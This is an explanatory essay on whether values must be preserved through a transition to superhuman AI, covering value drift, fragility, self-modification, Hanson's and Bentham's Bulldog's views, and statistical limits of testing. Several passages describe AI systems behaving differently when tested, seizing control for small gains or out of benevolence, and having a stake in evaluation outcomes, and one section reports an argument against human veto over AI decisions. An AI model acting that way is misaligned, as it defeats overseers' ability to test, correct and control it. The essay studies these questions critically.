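# Keeping the Same Values Through a Transition to Superhuman AI, and Why It Is Hard to Check

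## The claim and the terms needed to state it

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems become better than humans at nearly all intellectual work and take over most important decisions. Unlike earlier technologies, these systems could rebuild themselves or design their successors many times over. The values that guide the world could therefore be different by the end of the transition, without anyone having chosen the change.

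This worry leads to a claim with two parts. First, a transition to superhuman AI may count as a success only if the civilisation keeps roughly the same values through it. Second, it is much harder to be confident about this than about a physical feat, because no single event shows that values have been kept in the way that a spacecraft's arrival shows it has reached another star.

The claim grew out of a debate about why we see no aliens. The Great Filter is whatever stops almost all the matter in the universe from turning into what the forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* calls "expanding, lasting life" (UFAI is unfriendly AI). The empty sky is cause for alarm if the main obstacle is still ahead of humanity, but not if it is in the past, at the origin of life for example. One proposed way to find out where it lies is to build a self-copying probe and get it to another solar system.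 *In order to greatly reduce X-risk, design self-replicating spacecraft without AGI* takes this idea from a commenter called RussellThor and argues that success would put humanity past the filter, since nobody else within view appears to have done it. The other way to get past the filter would be to come out of the AI transition with values more or less intact, which is harder to be sure about.

### Surviving, expanding and keeping values

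Put like that, the claim does not distinguish between three things a civilisation could keep or lose: its physical existence, its capacity to expand, and its values. The Great Filter concerns only expansion. In *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, Stuart Armstrong dismissed AI as a candidate for the filter in a single line, arguing that an AI would probably expand through the universe itself. Even if it destroyed its makers first, distant astronomers could still see its expansion.

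A commenter under *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* gave the usual reason to expect such an AI to expand, which is that the universe holds a limited amount of free energy and more of it helps with almost any goal. There may be exceptions. An AI that cared only about keeping its reward signal at the maximum might have little use for other stars, as a commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* observed. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* answers that it is contrived to imagine a system aggressive enough to wipe out its creators but then content to stay at home forever. That seems right for the typical case, though nobody has any data on alien AIs.

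A civilisation can pass the Great Filter without keeping human values. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. If such an AI filled the galaxy with its machines, that would count as passing the filter, just as it would if humanity's descendants settled the galaxy for reasons people today would recognise. Humans could also survive as a small pocket inside a civilisation with quite different goals. Or they could keep their lives and their values but never leave the solar system, in which case the astronomer would count them as having failed to pass the filter. The Great Filter argument therefore doesn't support the requirement about values, which needs its own ethical defence.

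### Values, drift and endorsement

Values are what an agent or society aims at for its own sake, not as a means to something else. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the online companion to a book on AI risk, illustrates the difference with someone who likes orange juice and opens her car door in order to drive to the shop for some. If she learns that the shop has run out, she has no reason to drive, but she likes orange juice as much as before. In the standard theory of rational choice, agents change only in this way. New information changes an agent's estimate of what each action will lead to, but not its utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A person, however, may come to value a means as an end, for example by growing fond of a road after driving down it a hundred times.

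A claim that values have changed requires reference values, the set of values, fixed at a stated time, with which later values are compared. The choice of reference matters. Tomasik points out in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and gender equality. If the peasants' values are the reference, Europe has already failed to keep the same values.

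Suppose a woman eats meat without much thought at thirty, but at forty she doesn't eat it and thinks eating it is wrong. Her values at thirty are the reference.

She may have met an argument. She already minded cruelty to dogs, somebody asked her what the relevant difference was between a dog and a pig, and she couldn't find one. If her younger self, given the same facts and time to think, would have accepted the conclusion, this is an endorsed change: a change in values that the earlier values would accept, for instance because it follows from better reasoning. (If all she learned was how farms treat pigs, her values may not have changed at all, only her view of what serves them.)

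Or she may have moved in with people who sneered at her for eating meat until she gave it up and, in time, sincerely came to feel as they did. Her younger self, told exactly how this would happen, would probably have objected. If so, this is value drift, a change in values that a fully informed agent with the earlier values would not endorse. Or she may have had a brain injury and woken up with a moral revulsion at meat that nobody had argued her into. That is also drift, unless her younger self would have welcomed the result.

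She eats the same food in all three cases, and if a friend asks whether she stands by her present views, she says yes each time. The cases differ in what her earlier self would have concluded if given information she never had. This is why the later values have to be endorsed from the standpoint of the earlier ones. *Value drift threat models*, a forum post about how an AI's goals might change from one generation to the next, describes a hypothetical AI that notices its values shifting and calls the shift correct moral reasoning, much as people now describe the move from accepting slavery to abhorring it. The AI might be right, but its own approval isn't evidence either way.

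In this definition, "endorse" could apply to the way the values changed or to the result. The younger woman might have hated the bullying and still welcomed what it led to. But writers on the subject use similar definitions. Tomasik defines goal preservation as preventing drift except, perhaps, where the current goals approve of the change. A commenter on *Value drift threat models* defines drift as change that current values don't endorse, and adds that a rapid and permanent change of surroundings is enough to cause it, in humans as well as AIs, even without a new agent.

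Lock-in is a state in which a set of values or institutions can persist almost indefinitely. Those values may be very different from the ones a civilisation started with, so lock-in is not the same as keeping one's values, though the two are easy to confuse. Tomasik compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls randomly for long enough may drop into the hole and stay there. He thinks it plausible that, even if a future civilisation does eventually fix its goals, they will by then be almost completely alien by present standards.

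### How a system changes itself

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own code, weights, memory or instructions, or builds a successor that takes its place. A successor is a system that results from self-modification or that an earlier system helped build. These definitions cover both minor and fundamental changes.

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output scores well by some measure. The network receives a text (the prompt) and produces more text. An agent built around such a model may also have a file describing its role and character, which is included in every prompt, and a store of notes from past work. The shallowest change is an edit to that file, which anyone can read, compare with the previous version and reverse. Changes to the notes are harder to judge,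 because a reviewer can read all the notes without knowing how much each will sway a later decision. Retraining the weights is a deeper change. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes it as changing the interpreter of the instruction rather than just the instruction. Reviewers then have to rely mostly on the system's behaviour to find out what changed. The deepest change is when a system designs a successor from scratch, because the successor inherits only what the designer carries over.

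A change at one depth can leave traces at another, as Tallam found in a small experiment. An agent's original self-description called for careful, hedged answers. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers and let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five awkward tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. The score was 2.0 under the original description and 7.0 under the edited one. When Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place, the score fell only to 5.4, so about two thirds of the increase remained.

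The edited description produced a score of 7.0 both with and without the memories, and this less obvious result may matter more. A reviewer watching that score would have had no reason to read the memories. The test used only five tasks, one small model and one AI judge, so it is more an illustration than a measurement, and decisiveness is more a manner of answering than a value. But the mechanism is simple enough that it probably applies to values too.

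### Why a network has no file of values

Checking whether a system has kept its values would be far easier if one could find those values inside it and compare them with last year's. This is possible in principle for the agent described in textbooks, whose utility function is a separate object that could be copied exactly into a successor. A trained network has no separate part that holds its values. Training adjusts whichever weights improve the score, and the weights that help produce grammatical sentences also help determine what the system pursues. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says of large complex systems in general that "a great many diverse parts end up influencing what such systems do".

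Researchers can rewrite particular associations in a model's weights, for example with a method called ROME, which Tallam cites. But changing one association is still far from locating everything that would lead a system to protect people when doing so meant giving something up. In practice, most evidence about a network's values comes from its behaviour. That evidence has a weakness, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

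### How drift arises

These writers describe roughly five ways values can drift: imperfect copying or training, goals tied to concepts that a smarter successor replaces, reflection, accumulated memory, and selection by competition.

Training is an imprecise way to install a goal because it favours behaviour that scores well, and different sets of goals can produce the same good behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. Every new round brings another chance of error. The per-step failure probability is the chance that one self-modification damages the values, given that all earlier ones did not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Tomasik quotes, argued that an AI which does not prove its changes correct runs this risk each time, and is therefore effectively guaranteed to go wrong over a billion changes. This conclusion holds only if the risk does not shrink fast enough as the systems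 get better at checking their own work.

A goal's wording can also stay the same while its meaning changes. A system that aims to protect people needs some idea of what a person is, and a successor with finer concepts will have to decide whether, say, a paused digital copy of somebody counts. Both systems would report the same goal, even if they disagreed about who counts as a person. *Value drift threat models* predicts that care for humans will be especially exposed to this, because each successor has its own concept of such care and, once the systems are powerful enough, nothing outside them can correct it. In contrast, seeking power and building tools tend to last from one generation to the next because the environment rewards them whatever else a system aims at.

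A system can also change its values by reflecting on them and tidying them up. *Value systematization* describes this process as a search for new concepts that subsume and simplify the old ones, with a trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness to the existing values. Its main example is utilitarianism, whose adherents start from much the same moral intuitions as everybody else and end up caring primarily about maximising welfare. Reflection can also discard values. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* gives the example of curiosity, which is a crude substitute for calculating what a piece of information is worth. An AI that could do the calculation directly might delete its curiosity unless it happened to value curiosity for its own sake.

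Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand what its makers had intended and correct its own goals to match. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* replies that an AI would judge any correction by the preferences it already had. Humans know that evolution "built" them to spread their genes, yet they don't devote their lives to donating sperm and eggs. This is a good argument against the idea that understanding is enough, but it doesn't show that reflection always makes things worse. An AI that began with a real desire to be corrected would judge changes by that desire too.

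A system is also likely to care whether its goals change. Tomasik repeats Steve Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books and whose goals an arsonist could rewrite so that it enjoyed burning them. The agent has a strong reason to prevent this, because its future self would destroy what it now cares about. But it may not be able to keep its goals even if it wants to, because an agent whose values are spread through a billion weights may not know what it has to protect.

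Memory is the least dramatic route. Tallam worries that memory updates could each look reasonable but together produce a course of behaviour nobody authorised. This could happen even if no single note in the store is wrong.

Competition can change the values of AI systems in two ways. First, Tomasik notes that rival systems may each face pressure to improve themselves quickly and check their goals less carefully. Second, competition can select for variants that spread well, whatever their values. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* argues that an AI spreading between the stars could not keep its copies identical, because messages take years to arrive and each copy has to adapt to local materials, and that the variants that spread best would become the most common. One reply is that an agent with enough foresight can compete as hard as any other and later use the resources it gains to pursue its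 own values. That works if the agent can ensure with little effort that its successors share those values. Otherwise, it is at a disadvantage against agents that would accept any successor and so don't need to make that effort.

Competition can change a society's values while every member's values stay the same. Hanson, again as reported by Tomasik, allows that designers might one day build AIs whose values are stored in small, redundant parts, insulated from the rest of the system, and so drift much less. But the AIs whose values helped them gain resources would come to hold a larger share, and an inspector who examined the AIs one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

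## Ethical argument: must the values stay the same?

Whether values must stay the same through the AI transition depends on what people want from the transition. They might want to stay alive, to make the future good by present values, to make it good by whatever standard is actually correct, or to have their present efforts affect the far future in predictable ways. Only some of these goals require values to stay even roughly the same.

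Of the things people might want from powerful AIs, survival requires the least agreement in values. An entirely selfish man doesn't share the values of the rest of the world, which is billions of times more powerful than he is and could quickly take everything he owns. It leaves him alone because of laws, moral norms and some regard for a fellow human. People could live among powerful AIs on similar terms if the AIs' restraint lasted, even if they had very strange ideas about art or how to use Jupiter.

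But people could lose control even to an AI whose values they share. If an AI could take over the world with almost no effort or risk, it might do so for a tiny gain. Even if a future run by humans would give it 99% of what it wants, the other 1% could be reason enough. A benevolent AI might take control to look after everybody, unless it objected to taking control as such.

The claim that values must stay the same is much more plausible if the aim is a future that is good by present values than if the aim is a future that is good by the correct standard. Most of the dispute is about how much sameness the first aim requires. If present values contain a serious mistake, preserving them perfectly would preserve the mistake. Achieving the second aim would then require keeping the ability to notice mistakes and the willingness to act on them.

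Predictable effects are the hardest to achieve, because present choices about values have lasting effects only if their influence doesn't fade and civilisations don't all converge on the same values. Suppose researchers make the first superhuman AIs share human values, but after a thousand years those values have drifted to wherever they would have gone anyway. In a future of a billion years, the researchers have influenced one millionth of it. That may be well worth doing, but it doesn't secure the future. The choice of starting values also makes no difference in the long run if every thoughtful civilisation ends up with the same values, though the researchers could still affect whether there is a thoughtful civilisation at all.

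### Value fragility

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for preservation in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. He was happy to imagine a future very unlike the present, and thought success would look like a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share. But he thought this would happen only if something in that galaxy still cared about what makes a future worth having.

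Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. An AI with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another AI might want the feelings of discovery and friendship without caring whether there were any discoveries or friends. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy them (Yudkowsky wasn't sure such a mind is possible). Each of these AIs has nearly all human values, but most people would consider the future it produces close to worthless.

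The examples work because value in them behaves more like a product than a sum. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each with a score from 0 to 1. If the future's value is the average of the scores, losing one ingredient removes a tenth of the value, but if it is the product, losing one removes all of it. Even if the scores multiply, an AI that got every ingredient 95% right would still achieve about 60% of the possible value, since 0.95 to the tenth power is 0.60. The examples all leave an ingredient out entirely, so they don't show that getting everything slightly wrong would be fatal. Yudkowsky claimed only that some single losses would destroy all value.

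One objection is that any intelligent agent has a use for novelty, because it needs to learn about situations it hasn't met yet. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* answers that boredom, like curiosity, is only one way to get an agent to explore. An efficient agent explores only as long as exploring helps it achieve its goals. Someone who moves to a town for a year and only wants good dinners might sensibly try a new restaurant every night for the first month, then eat at the best one for the other eleven. Humans want regular novelty for its own sake, which efficiency doesn't require. This is a good reply for an agent that has mostly worked out its surroundings. An agent with clever rivals would have to keep exploring for much longer, but it would do so to win, and its discoveries might not give anybody pleasure.

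### Small errors under strong optimisation

Another, more general argument concerns what happens when a powerful agent pursues nearly the right goal. Among ordinary schools, exam results are a decent guide to how much the children learn. But someone with unlimited money and power who was told to maximise exam results would soon consider options that no ordinary school has, such as printing the answers on the desks. Among those options, high exam results would be very weak evidence of learning.

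A right and a wrong set of values can agree closely about familiar options but disagree over a much larger range. If their rankings are unrelated across that larger range, the future that ranks highest by the wrong values is on average no better by the right values than a future picked at random. Most random arrangements of matter are worthless, so that future probably would be too.

How far this goes depends on how much the AI wants. An AI that wants at least one paperclip has no use for the galaxy once it has one, but an AI that wants as many as possible is never satisfied. Humans might also do quite well if the AI cares enough about how things go by human standards to act on it, and if what humans want would take only a small share of its resources. Even otherwise, not everyone stands to lose much. Someone whose main concern is to prevent suffering might be nearly as content with a galaxy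 of paperclips as with a galaxy of rocks.

An AI that maximizes paperclips is a little unfair as an example, because its goal isn't a slightly wrong version of human values. A fairer example would be an AI that tries to be helpful and honest but has an odd idea of honesty. Nobody has shown how strongly such an AI would have to pursue that idea before the results became disastrous.

Having many AIs instead of one might not help. If they divided up the universe and each pursued its own goal, the result could be paperclips in one region and staples in another. Still, many people feel that a balance of power would be safer for values, and they may be partly right, because agents that need each other's cooperation have a reason to reward considerate behaviour. But that reason lasts only while they need each other, and humans may not have much to offer the AIs.

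The argument also applies to humans, since no two people have exactly the same values. If slight differences removed nearly all of a future's value, an ordinary woman should regard her neighbour's ideal future as almost worthless, and few people believe that. Perhaps the two would agree after enough reflection, so their values don't differ in the relevant sense. But then some imperfect AIs might also come to share our values by reflecting. Or perhaps slight differences remove much less of a future's value.

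The fragility argument is convincing for an AI that lacks a whole component of human value and tries to acquire all the resources it can, but it is much weaker for an AI whose values are slightly wrong and that seeks only modest resources.

### Value deathism

A common response is that values have always changed and nobody can stop future generations from having different ones, so there is nothing to regret. Critics call this attitude value deathism, after "deathism", a derogatory name for the view that death must be fine because nobody can avoid it.

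This is bad reasoning in both cases, because something can be unavoidable and still be bad. If a gradual drift over a thousand years ends with the same indifferent civilisation as a sudden replacement, present values fare equally badly from then on. The outcome also matters even if nobody alive today will see it. People care about what happens after they die, and hardly anyone would accept $1,000 a year for life on condition that somebody tortured their family a minute after their death.

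But a future steered by other values could still be better than the realistic alternative, even if it isn't the best possible future by present values. Suppose that successors who have drifted put only 60% of their effort into things people now care about, but are ten times as capable as successors who haven't. By present values, they achieve six times as much. These figures are invented, and the calculation fails if the missing 40% includes something as important as boredom. Still, the example shows that drift can be worth accepting.

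### Letting values mature

Many people who fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave a wasteland don't want human values to stay as they are. They hope their descendants will care about things that would baffle them, as parents and children have long baffled each other. Yudkowsky's position allows for this, because he says in *Value is Fragile* that people give up an old rule "at the behest of some higher rule", which is also part of human values.

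The philosopher Agnes Callard makes a related point to Hanson in "Can We Change Values?", an episode of their podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*. Someone who criticises her own values for being inconsistent does so because she values consistency. If she were content to want the blue pen today and the red pen tomorrow, she would have no reason to make that criticism.

People's values don't come neatly sorted into deep values and means to them. A woman who gives up meat after an argument may be applying an old concern for animals or acquiring a new one, and she may not know which. This is a difficulty for the view that people's deepest values never properly change and that everything else is a means to them. On that view, the disagreement between those who want to preserve values and those who want them to change would be largely verbal, because the first group would be talking about the deep values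 and the second about the rest.

There is also a positive case for keeping change possible. John Stuart Mill argued that people have often been mistaken about morality, so they are probably mistaken about something now and should protect the freedom to find out. He was writing about free speech, but later commentators have extended the argument to people's whole plans of life. Someone who had to choose the rules of a society without knowing her place in it would presumably want that freedom. On this view, some changes in values are legitimate because people bring them about through their own thinking and choices, and a society that prevents such changes wrongs its members even if their present values are quite good.

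Writing down reference values can do damage. Schools give grades because they are easy to compare, but teachers and students then concentrate on raising them and pay less attention to curiosity, which grades measure badly. An AI that sorts job applications by a firm's stated criteria could neglect what those criteria miss even more thoroughly. A human reading the applications might come across somebody unusual and realise that the firm had been looking for the wrong thing, whereas the AI would reject that applicant. A written list of values is therefore safe only if there is some way to discover what it leaves out.

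### Was past change progress?

Mill's argument assumes that past changes in values were corrections. But we judge those changes by the values they produced, so they would look like corrections even if they weren't.

Suppose a society's values wander at random along a line, one step each year, and each generation measures moral progress by how close values are to its own. In a random walk, the average squared distance between two points grows in proportion to the time between them, so the values of 500 years ago will tend to be further from today's than the values of 100 years ago. A historian would therefore see steady progress towards the truth, even though the changes were random. By the same reasoning, she should expect future values to move steadily away from hers.

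Some real moral change was different. Someone who preached liberty and owned slaves could be criticized by his own standards, and when such people changed their minds because of that criticism, they had reasons at the time. Those reasons are evidence of endorsed change, while the later approval of their great-grandchildren is not. So anyone who wants values to mature still needs a way to tell endorsed change from drift without relying on hindsight.

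There is a clear answer to what someone with the earlier values would have accepted only if reflection leads to the same conclusions whatever route it takes. Suppose a woman would give up meat if she heard the arguments in one order and keep eating it if she heard them in another. Then there is no single answer to what she would have accepted once informed. Slightly different versions of one person would probably reach mostly the same conclusions. Nobody knows whether this is true of whole societies, let alone of humans and AIs together.

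The test may be useful even without full convergence. If the woman would reject a change whatever order she heard the arguments in, the change is drift. This would probably catch cases like the brain injury described earlier. It would still leave many cases in dispute, where she might have come to accept the successor's values but wouldn't necessarily have done so.

### Why ask more of AIs than of grandchildren?

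Hanson thinks that much of this worry isn't specifically about AI. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, describes him as reframing fears of AI doom as part of a broader fear of changing values and of the future in general. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. One of the book's premises, as Hanson summarises it, is that knowing that natural selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what the mind will want in other circumstances. But natural selection produced humans, so if the premise is a good reason to expect AIs to create a worthless future, it would seem to be a reason to worry about grandchildren with new technology as well.

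A similar argument compares AI succession to the turnover of generations. Everyone alive today will presumably die and be succeeded by people with somewhat different values, which most people regard as sad but tolerable. It is unclear why succession by AIs would be so much worse. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to everyone's welfare has no reason to prefer biological successors as such. Giving the first superhuman AIs human values would also not be enough to preserve those values, because variation and selection would keep changing the values of later AIs.

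Critics reply that grandchildren share genes, a culture and often decades of life with their grandparents, so they are far more likely than future AIs to care about the same things. Their tastes may differ, but they still love their friends and hate being lonely. Defenders of the comparison answer that future AIs won't be arbitrary minds either, since companies train them on human writing and for human purposes. Ethics can't settle this dispute, because it is about how similar the values would in fact be.

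The utilitarian version also requires that the AIs have welfare. If they have no experiences or preferences that matter morally, a civilisation of them adds nothing to total welfare. Some defenders of the comparison accept this and think that many future AIs will have welfare, but that is still an assumption.

If AIs and grandchildren are alike in every relevant way, one could conclude that drift in AIs is acceptable, but one could equally conclude that drift between human generations is worse than people think. A reply to Hanson in the forum discussion *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* recommends taking more time. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, it can wait more than ten years before giving up and leaving the outcome to evolution. This seems right to the extent that waiting is reversible. A civilisation can hold its values steady while it thinks and let them drift later,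 but once they have drifted it may no longer want to go back. The reply concedes that there is a danger of holding them steady forever.

Hanson doesn't welcome every kind of drift. In an interview for The Generalist's *Modern meditations* series, he argues that cultures improve through natural selection, which requires plenty of variation, strong selection and relatively little internal drift. He judges a culture there by whether it grows and thrives, which isn't the same as whether it is good. But this means he also thinks values can change in better and worse ways.

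### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than tolerating changes in AI values. He wants humans to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that do moral philosophy and revise their values as a result. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

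He describes three kinds of future: an optimal world guided entirely by the right values, a compromise world guided by a bargain among reasonable moral views, and an unguided world that, much like today's, nobody is steering towards anything in particular. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise world, and so less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. He expects continued human control to produce an unguided world. Most of the case for taking such a large risk depends on these two guesses.

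Population ethics illustrates why he thinks mistakes could be so harmful. Totalists judge a population by its total welfare. Critical-level theorists think an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and someone creates a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 each. A totalist counts a gain of one trillion, while a critical-level theorist subtracts 10 from each life's welfare and counts a loss of nine trillion. If AIs filled the universe with lives on totalist principles and totalism was wrong, they might have caused a catastrophe while trying to do good.

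Yudkowsky and Bentham's Bulldog both accept value fragility, the view that most of the possible value lies in a small target. Yudkowsky infers that humanity must keep the values that can hit it, while Bentham's Bulldog infers that present values have almost certainly missed it. If small errors lose little value, both have less reason for alarm.

Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping humans in charge with AIs as advisers, because he expects people to ignore the advice. He says that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and that most people would be no more willing to reorganise the galaxy for the benefit of wild animals. He compares a human veto over wiser AIs to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Unlike in chess, though, there is no agreed way to find out who is better at moral judgement, which is much of the reason for wanting a veto.

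He answers the fear of alien values with a dilemma. Either values stay roughly the same over very long periods, which would require lock-in, or they drift. Lock-in would have been terrible if the ancient Egyptians had achieved it. If values drift, they will become alien even without reflective AIs.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that values change a great deal while the standards for changing them stay the same. Bentham's Bulldog considers preserving only the most important values, but he treats this as equivalent to his own compromise, in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens in distant space. His plan depends on keeping the deeper values everywhere, which is different from keeping some regions under human values. Before any handoff, he wants AIs whose desires change only for good reasons and who refuse to lock in their conclusions too early. Those are values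 too, and the plan would fail if the AIs lost them.

### Does the argument need moral realism?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Bentham's Bulldog says his proposal works whether or not they are right. If there are moral truths, the AIs should find and follow them. If there aren't, they should make decisions like a parliament whose members represent the views people would hold after reflection. The parliament might have 50% totalists, 20% critical-level theorists and 30% who hold a person-affecting view, according to which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people.

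So if moral realism is false, the proposal amounts to preserving human values in an improved form, and it faces the same problem about convergence. If the views people reach on reflection depend on which arguments they hear first, there may be no correct number of seats to give the totalists.

Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, also does not assume that moral realism is true. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, it says it wants Claude to be good according to the "true, universal ethics" if there is one. If there isn't, the standard is the consensus that would emerge from human moral traditions if they grew in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus either, the standard is the document's ideals, as refined by processes that people committed to those ideals would readily endorse. Both fallbacks rely on endorsement, so they need the same test as the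 other views.

If realism is true, a different difficulty is explaining why someone who loves forests should follow a moral truth that gives forests no weight. Bentham's Bulldog compares her to someone about to drink from a poisoned glass, who has a reason to put it down even though he doesn't know about the poison. But the drinker already wanted to stay alive, so learning about the poison doesn't change his aims, whereas learning that forests don't matter would change hers. Bentham's Bulldog also gives a better argument, that a true claim about what is worth caring about is by definition a claim about what she should care about. Realists can accept this. Even so, an AI might be clever enough to discover such a truth and not be moved by it. Forethought's podcast with Bentham's Bulldog covers, among other subjects, why smart AIs won't necessarily converge on good values.

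### What each side would have to check

People who only want to survive have the least to verify. They need to know only that whoever holds power still treats humans with restraint, which they can see in behaviour. But the first clear sign that the restraint has gone may come too late to be useful.

People who want to preserve values have to know the reference values in enough detail to notice what is missing. This is hard because few people would think to list some of the most important values, such as boredom.

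Those who want endorsed change have to examine how the values changed as well as what they became. They need a record of what persuaded each successor and some way of putting the same considerations to a system that still has the earlier values. Developers could keep a copy of the earlier system and ask whether it endorses the change, which isn't possible with people. But the copy might not be able to follow the argument, or a much cleverer successor might be able to persuade it of anything.

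Someone who accepts Hanson's comparison, or who would be happy with any successors that had good lives, has less to check. They still need to know that the successors' lives can go well at all, and that competition isn't selecting for successors whose lives can't.

Bentham's Bulldog has the longest list. He wants AIs that behave well in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or else a way to read their motives from their inner workings. He would ask professional philosophers whether the AIs were better at philosophy than the best humans, test the AIs on something like running a company, and ideally keep an early handoff reversible. Once satisfied that the AIs were good philosophers, he would ask them whether they had found objective moral truths. Fin Moorhouse, who hosted him on Forethought's podcast, doubted that AIs could repeatedly judge their own philosophical progress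 as well as the plan requires.

They also discussed training AIs with different rules for weighing evidence and checking whether the AIs agreed, though agreement would mean less if they had all learned from the same books. If human judges marked down every moral conclusion that struck them as weird, the AIs would learn to offer familiar ones, and the handoff could lock in mediocre values.

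## What tests can show, compared with a physical demonstration

All of these checks rely at least partly on tests, in which someone puts a system in a situation and sees what it does. Tests have settled difficult questions in physics. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing cadmium rod in stages out of a pile of graphite and uranium. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until that afternoon, when it kept rising while the rod stayed still. This was the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, and observers could see it on the instruments without relying on Fermi's word.

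The result was decisive because the physicists had agreed beforehand what would count as a chain reaction and had an instrument that could detect one. They could stop the reaction with the control rod and start it again, and Soviet physicists did the same with their own pile in 1946. The uranium also could not change its behavior to influence what people concluded about it.

The claim that an AI has kept its makers' values is harder to test than a physical claim. People disagree about which changes count as drift, so testers have no agreed criterion. They could choose a narrower one, such as that the system never deceives its operators for its own ends, but they would still see only its behavior. An AI that protects people because it cares about them may act just like one that does so because somebody is watching. The AI may also have a stake in the result, since a bad one could lead its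 developers to change its goals.

Repeatability is the only way AI looks better than the pile. Testers can restore a saved copy of a model and run the same test a million times, but they can't rerun the AI transition.

A single chain reaction is enough to show that one is possible. But the claim that a system has kept its values covers how it would act in every important situation it might face, so one good action is very little evidence for it. Some physical claims are similarly broad. For example, no short test can show that an airliner's software will never cause a crash. Part of the difficulty with values is therefore the general problem of ruling out rare failures, which engineers have studied for decades.

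### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make n passes even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. An AI that made a million decisions a day could fail 300 times a day without exceeding that bound. Lowering the bound to one in a billion requires about three billion trials without a failure.

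*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines how long it would take to test programs that control things like aircraft and nuclear reactors. It considers a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. A program that only just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. A tester with one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies could still expect to wait 114 years.

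Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how strongly someone who started with no opinion should believe that a program will keep working after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Anyone much more confident than that must have grounds other than the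 failure-free run.

A development method's record of success might provide such grounds, but it helps less than one would hope. If we again start with no opinion, and a method has worked all n times it was tried, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A method that had preserved values through ten successors in a row would have an 11/12 chance of working on the eleventh, and so about an 8% risk of failing. This assumes that preserving values is no harder with the eleventh successor than with the first ten, and that the developer was right that the method worked on those ten.

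If each trial took a minute, 10,000 copies of a model could finish three billion trials in about seven months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had already made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for judging whether an answer was correct. In tests of a model's values, the corresponding doubts are more serious than the shortage of trials ever was.

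### Situations nobody has tested

A bound from testing applies only to the kinds of situation the tests sampled. Littlewood and Strigini called it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Suppose an AI completes 10,000 trials without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate in familiar situations. Suppose also that 1% of the situations it will meet after the transition are of a new kind. The tests don't rule out failure in every one of those, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate is about 1.03%. Further testing in familiar situations cannot bring that bound below 1%.

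Probably more than 1% of the situations AIs face after the transition will be unlike those in which they were tested. Suppose a bookkeeper processes 10,000 invoices honestly while an auditor reads every one. That is good evidence about how she will handle the next invoice, but much weaker evidence about what she would do if she owned the bank and there were no auditors. The transition moves AIs from a position like the first to one like the second. Testers can simulate that kind of power, but actually giving it to a system means taking the risk that the test was supposed to assess.

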